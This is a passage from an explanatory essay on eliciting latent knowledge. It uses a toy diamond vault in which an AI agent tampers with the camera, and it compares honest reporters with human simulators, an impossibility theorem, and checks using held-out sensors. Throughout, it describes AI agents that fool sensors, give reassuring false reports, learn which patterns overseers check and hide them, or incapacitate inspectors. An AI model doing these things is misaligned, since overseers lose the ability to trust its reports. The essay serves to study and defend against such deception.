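The first of these requires more than decodable information. If a probe finds a representation of the gap that the rest of the network doesn't use, that representation doesn't count, because it doesn't improve the model's performance.

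The second sign suggests that an agent that succeeds with COVER knows about the photo, but not that it knows the diamond is gone. Suppose an agent chooses COVER and forecasts a diamond on the screen with probability 0.995, but answers "no" when its owner asks whether a photo covers the lens. With the photo up, the forecast's error is about 0.007 bits. If "no" were the right answer, the screen would show a diamond only if the real one survived, which happens half the time, and the same forecast's error would average 3.8 bits.

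If instead the diamond is gone and the agent answers that it is there, the forecast's average loss is about 0.08 bits, because the photo might fall. The loss would be 0.007 bits if the diamond really were there.

These signs don't require a planner. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues write that the problem carries over almost unchanged to agents that learn without a predictive model, and to any other system trained by gradient descent, if the system has acquired some "knowledge" that helps it do well. The kinds of tampering system differ largely in whether they have acquired such knowledge.

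### A planner that keeps track of the diamond

Suppose the planner's model represents both the photo and the diamond behind it. The obvious way to extract this knowledge is to train a reporter on plans simple enough for people to judge. A weak AI operates the vault, sometimes tampering in ways that are easy to spot, and people label what happened. The developers adjust the reporter until its answers match the labels, and hope that it stays honest about plans that people can't follow.

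Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that could result from this. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor's model contains into human terms. For example, if the model records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

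In the table below, both reporters answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" The last row uses the second vault from earlier, where the thief always takes the diamond if the photo stays up.

| What happens | What a person sees | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD succeeds | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| GUARD fails | An empty vault | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photo and takes the diamond | An obvious fake | No | No |
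| COVER, and the photo stays up | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, so both reporters get a perfect score. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it copies the mistakes.

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer might check three others and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates this viewer would get the case wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all hundred flaws would get it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

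Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. This favours the translator over the human simulator only if defining human concepts in the predictor's terms is simpler than modelling how people think. Those definitions get longer as the predictor grows more complex. If it reasons about individual atoms, defining "diamond" or "person" in its terms could take more space than describing how people think.

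A third idea is to look for patterns in a reporter's answers that only a simulator would produce. In the earlier example of repeated memory access, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and 1% to a successful defence. A person who doesn't understand the memory trick considers both unlikely, and about equally so. When the footage shows a diamond, that person therefore considers the two explanations equally probable. The predictor expects such footage half the time, so a human simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, and almost never reports both at once. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and treats the two as independent. Overseers could penalise answers in which one explanation so strongly rules out the other. However, Christiano and colleagues describe how a dishonest reporter might learn which patterns the overseers check and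 remove them from its answers.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ways to elicit latent knowledge and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. Proposals in one group would reward a reporter for giving different answers about two worlds that look the same on camera. The translator does this when the diamond is stolen in only one of them. The counterexample is a simulator, which can earn the same reward by choosing at random among the stories a person would find believable.

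Another proposal is to penalise answers that change abruptly. In a series of cases, a thief puts up a screen in one second, half a second, a quarter of a second and so on, until it goes up between two frames of video. At that point the simulator's answer flips, although almost nothing in the world has changed. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor might store its model as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would barely alter the predictor but would greatly alter what it represents, so an honest translation would also change abruptly.

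Christiano and colleagues want a remedy that works in every case they can imagine, and none of these does. In practice, they would train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any reporter indicated tampering. A faulty reporter has probably become a human simulator, and human simulators err by giving reassuring answers, so a report of tampering deserves more trust than a report of none. This reasoning would fail if the training rewarded any reporter for giving alarming answers.

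### Why correct feedback isn't enough

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes the worry about human simulators. They call an answer *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. During training, an *evaluator* accepts an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. It generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator needn't be a person.

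Their theorem assumes the following:

- The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but does make some under at least one other condition.
- The training method is *indifferent*, meaning that it may produce any agent that performs optimally under the training conditions.

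The conclusion is that the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pieces of code, and an engineer labels every one correctly. An honest agent, which reports whether the code works, scores 1,000, and so does a simulator, which reports what the engineer would think. The developers then give both agents 100 pieces of code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent calls all of them faulty and the simulator calls all of them correct, but the developers could not have distinguished the two agents by their training scores.

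The proof generalises this using an agent that has an accurate model of the world and aims to match the evaluator under all conditions. The evaluator's beliefs are true under the training conditions, so the agent performs optimally there, and an indifferent method may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong under other conditions, the agent repeats the error.

This is why the theorem applies even to a planner that knows exactly where the diamond is. The agent in the proof correctly models both the code and the engineer, but its training doesn't favor answering from one part of that model over the other. Using a probe to find a representation of the gap inside a network doesn't remove the difficulty, because an evaluation simulator could contain one too.

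A companion theorem covers mistakes during training. Suppose 10 of the subtle bugs get into the training set and the engineer misses them all. The honest agent now scores 990 and the simulator 1,000, so the best-scoring agent is dishonest. This happens only if the agent can predict the mistakes. If the engineer's errors are random slips in 1% of cases, the agent's best guess at the engineer's label is still the truth, so the honest policy still scores best.

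The title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* overstates the theorem, which establishes that a training method indifferent among equally good solutions *may* produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods prefer some equally good solutions to others, and the penalties that Christiano and colleagues consider are attempts to create the right preference. Developers could also give feedback based on the agent's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. The theorem does rule out a guarantee of honesty that rests only on grading the agent's answers correctly.

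Their definition of honesty also has an awkward consequence in the original toy vault. After COVER, if the predicted picture shows a diamond, there is a 0.503 chance that the diamond is there. The honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" is therefore "yes", the same as the human simulator's. An owner would learn much more by asking for the probability or whether a photo covers the lens.

### A planner that tracks only the tampering

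The question about the photo becomes essential if the planner's model stops tracking the diamond once the lens is covered. An honest reporter has no information about the hidden diamond in that case, and with the lazy predictor described earlier, it might answer about a simulated diamond instead. But it can still report that something has come between the camera and the vault.

Overseers should therefore ask about every step of the plan, not only its end. If a thief takes the diamond at step 10 and the photo goes up in front of the camera at step 11, a predictor may have discarded the information about the theft by step 12, because the theft no longer affects the footage. A reporter that answers at every step would already have reported the theft at step 10. If the photo goes up first, the step-by-step answers at least give the diamond's last known position and the time after which the footage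 is no longer evidence of where it is.

The overseers can also ask *why* a picture looks normal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Usually it looks the same because nothing happened to it. If someone replaced it with an identical chair, it looks the same because they chose the replacement to match. The reporter needn't explain how the swap worked, and could even attribute it to something beyond human understanding, as long as it doesn't claim that the same chair was there all along. A model that tracks only the tampering should have enough information to answer this kind of question about a camera.

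We might also be able to calculate what the predictor left out. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post about detecting tampering, John Wentworth speculates that one could extract the predictor's model of the world and compute its implications, including those the predictor never computed. In the toy vault, the model contains a rule, learned while the lens was clear, that an unguarded diamond survives half the time. Someone could apply that rule while the photo covers the lens and get a 0.5 probability that the diamond survives. That estimate would be right in the original vault but badly wrong in the second, where the thief behaves differently once the photo is up.

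The planner may also have information that the predictor lacks. In the comments on *Is ELK enough?*, one reader described a design that would use this information. A large shared network does most of the computation, and three small components branch off from it to forecast, choose actions and answer questions. Developers could also feed the planner's activations directly into the reporter. The reader thought that overseeing a separate planner without such access seemed obviously doomed in the worst case, because the planner "knows" how and why it chose a plan. Plagiarism is similarly easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text.

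Another reader asked why the planner would be under any pressure to hide something if it only picks plans that the reporter approves. The answer depends on how the system finds its plans. A brute-force search only compares the scores it receives, so it holds no knowledge to elicit. A trained planner might have learned which plans pass inspection, and that knowledge might exist only in the planner.

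Shimi pointed out that the ELK report doesn't state the need for access to the planner, though a footnote comes close. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume a brute-force search, but they add that if the system also learned a policy or a way of valuing positions, they would care about ELK for each of those models too. On that reading, an overseer of such a system needs to question those models as well as the predictor.

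### A habit with nothing to report

The Q-learner's three numbers stay the same whether or not the diamond is behind the photo, so it fails the first test for knowledge. An honest reporter could say only that COVER usually earns about 0.995. A reporter attached to this agent could give good answers about the diamond only by using a model of its own.

Other parts of the system may contain information that the finished agent lacks. PPO and many similar methods train a second network to estimate future reward, which developers often don't need after training. If this network has a memory, it may have to keep track of whether the diamond is still behind the photo, as in the earlier example of the thief who comes only once. If the agent learned to tamper by copying a planner, the planner may still contain the reasoning behind the tampering. It would therefore be sensible to keep these components,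 even if the finished agent runs without them.

Training records can also help expose tampering. Over 1,000 uses of each action, the camera would show an empty vault about 300 times under GUARD and only about 5 times under COVER. An owner who noticed that an unfamiliar action did so much better than the best known defence could visit the vault, and would find the photo up 99% of the time. The pattern is harder to notice when the action is a long sequence that looks different each time.

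An in-person inspection or an extra sensor should also be more reliable when the agent tampers out of habit than when it plans. Christiano and colleagues worry about a planner that incapacitates the human inspector and writes the inspection report itself. An agent acting out of habit would do that only if something similar had earned it reward before.

### A predictor that can't tell the difference

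If no efficient procedure separates tampering from success, neither mechanistic anomaly detection nor an honest reporter can tell them apart. Even perfect labels for every training case wouldn't help, because no practical reporter would label new cases reliably.

This obstacle differs from the one in the impossibility theorem, where an honest reporter exists but training may fail to find it. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, so they don't consider cases where the necessary computation would take too long.

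An honest system might still report how often plans of a certain kind involve tampering. In the earlier search for a number with a rare extra property, about 98% of the results would be Carmichael numbers. A reporter that knew plans came from a similar search could honestly warn against every one. The owner would then reject the few good plans too, because nothing would distinguish them from the bad ones.

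Christiano has no clear example of such a predictor, so this case may never arise. If it does, overseers would have to rely on plans they understand, limits on how the system searches for plans, or better sensors.

### Sensors that don't count towards the score

An extra sensor can help only if the tampering doesn't affect it. One way to make that more likely is to hold the sensor out, which means not training or scoring the system on its readings.

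In the version that ARC considers, people see the extra readings before they label the reporter's training data, but the predictor never has to forecast those readings. The labels therefore account for some tampering that people would otherwise have missed. ARC objects that the reporter could become a better human simulator, which would predict what all the sensors would show and what a person would conclude from them. It might detect the extra sensors or predict their positions from the owner's past behaviour. If it was uncertain whether a sensor existed, it could treat the sensor as present.

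Wentworth's proposal in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* tries to detect tampering without training a reporter. The predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the planner chooses plans using only some of them. For the chosen plan, the overseers compare the forecasts for those sensors with the forecasts for the rest and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

Suppose the toy vault has a pressure plate under the diamond. The agent can choose GUARD, COVER, or a more thorough option that covers the lens and puts a weight on the plate.

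| Action | Expected reward if camera and plate must both look good | Expected reward if only the camera counts | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| COVER | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| COVER plus a weight | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

A planner scored on both sensors has an incentive to fake both. If it is scored only on the camera, placing the weight adds nothing to its score, so even a tiny penalty for placing it makes plain COVER the best choice. The predictor then forecasts a 49.5% chance that the sensors will disagree, and the owner can reject the plan.

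The predictor must also forecast the plate's reading, so it has to track the diamond, or at least the weight on the pedestal. With only a camera and a perfect photo, it could treat "diamond there" and "diamond gone" as the same state. A held-out sensor of this kind can therefore restore a distinction that a predictor would otherwise drop. ARC's version doesn't do this, because its predictor never forecasts the extra readings.

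Wentworth's argument depends on the planner having no reason to fool the plate, but the planner could still fool it by accident. A counterfeit diamond of the right weight fools both sensors, and might be the easiest way to fool the camera. Commenters on the post pointed out that this risk grows as more sensors count towards the score, since the easiest trick is then more likely to fool every sensor. A plate is a better check on a camera than a second camera would be, because a screen in front of the pedestal could fool both cameras.

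A human thief may also want to fool every sensor. If the thief doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, overseers could look for that flaw in later footage. If the thief can study the real diamond, the readings may be identical whether or not a theft occurs, and Wentworth has no solution for that case.

The check also gets weaker with use. Suppose 1,000 plans have good camera forecasts, and 900 of them fake only the camera's readings, 50 also fake the plate's, and 50 fake neither. Checking the plate exposes the 900, but half of the remaining 100 still involve tampering. If the developers redesign the system until the mismatches stop, they may select for plans that fake both readings. One commenter said the method could be used once, to show that you have failed to solve ELK, and Wentworth agreed. Another thought the evidence would weaken gradually over several uses, particularly if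 the held-out sensors were hard to fake.

Some tampering might defeat any sensor. ARC imagines an army of tiny machines that replaces everything in a room with copies. If someone broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines would produce the sound of cracking and then a yolk. In that case, the overseers would again depend on what the system knows about its own plan.

### The four cases compared

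| Case | What the system represents | What overseers could elicit | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner tracks the tampering and the diamond | What determines the reading, and the real state | Whether the diamond is there and whether the camera can be trusted | Find a training method that favours the direct translator over the human simulator |
| The planner tracks only the tampering | What determines the reading | When the camera stopped showing the vault, and where the diamond was until then | Train an honest reporter, question it about the whole plan, and inspect any trained planner |
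| The tampering is a simple habit | How much reward each action brings | Nothing about the gap, unless another component knows it | Keep those components, search the training records, and use independent sensors |
| The predictor can't tell tampering from success | What both have in common | At most, how often plans of this kind tamper | Find out whether such predictors occur, and limit the search for plans or improve the sensors if they do |
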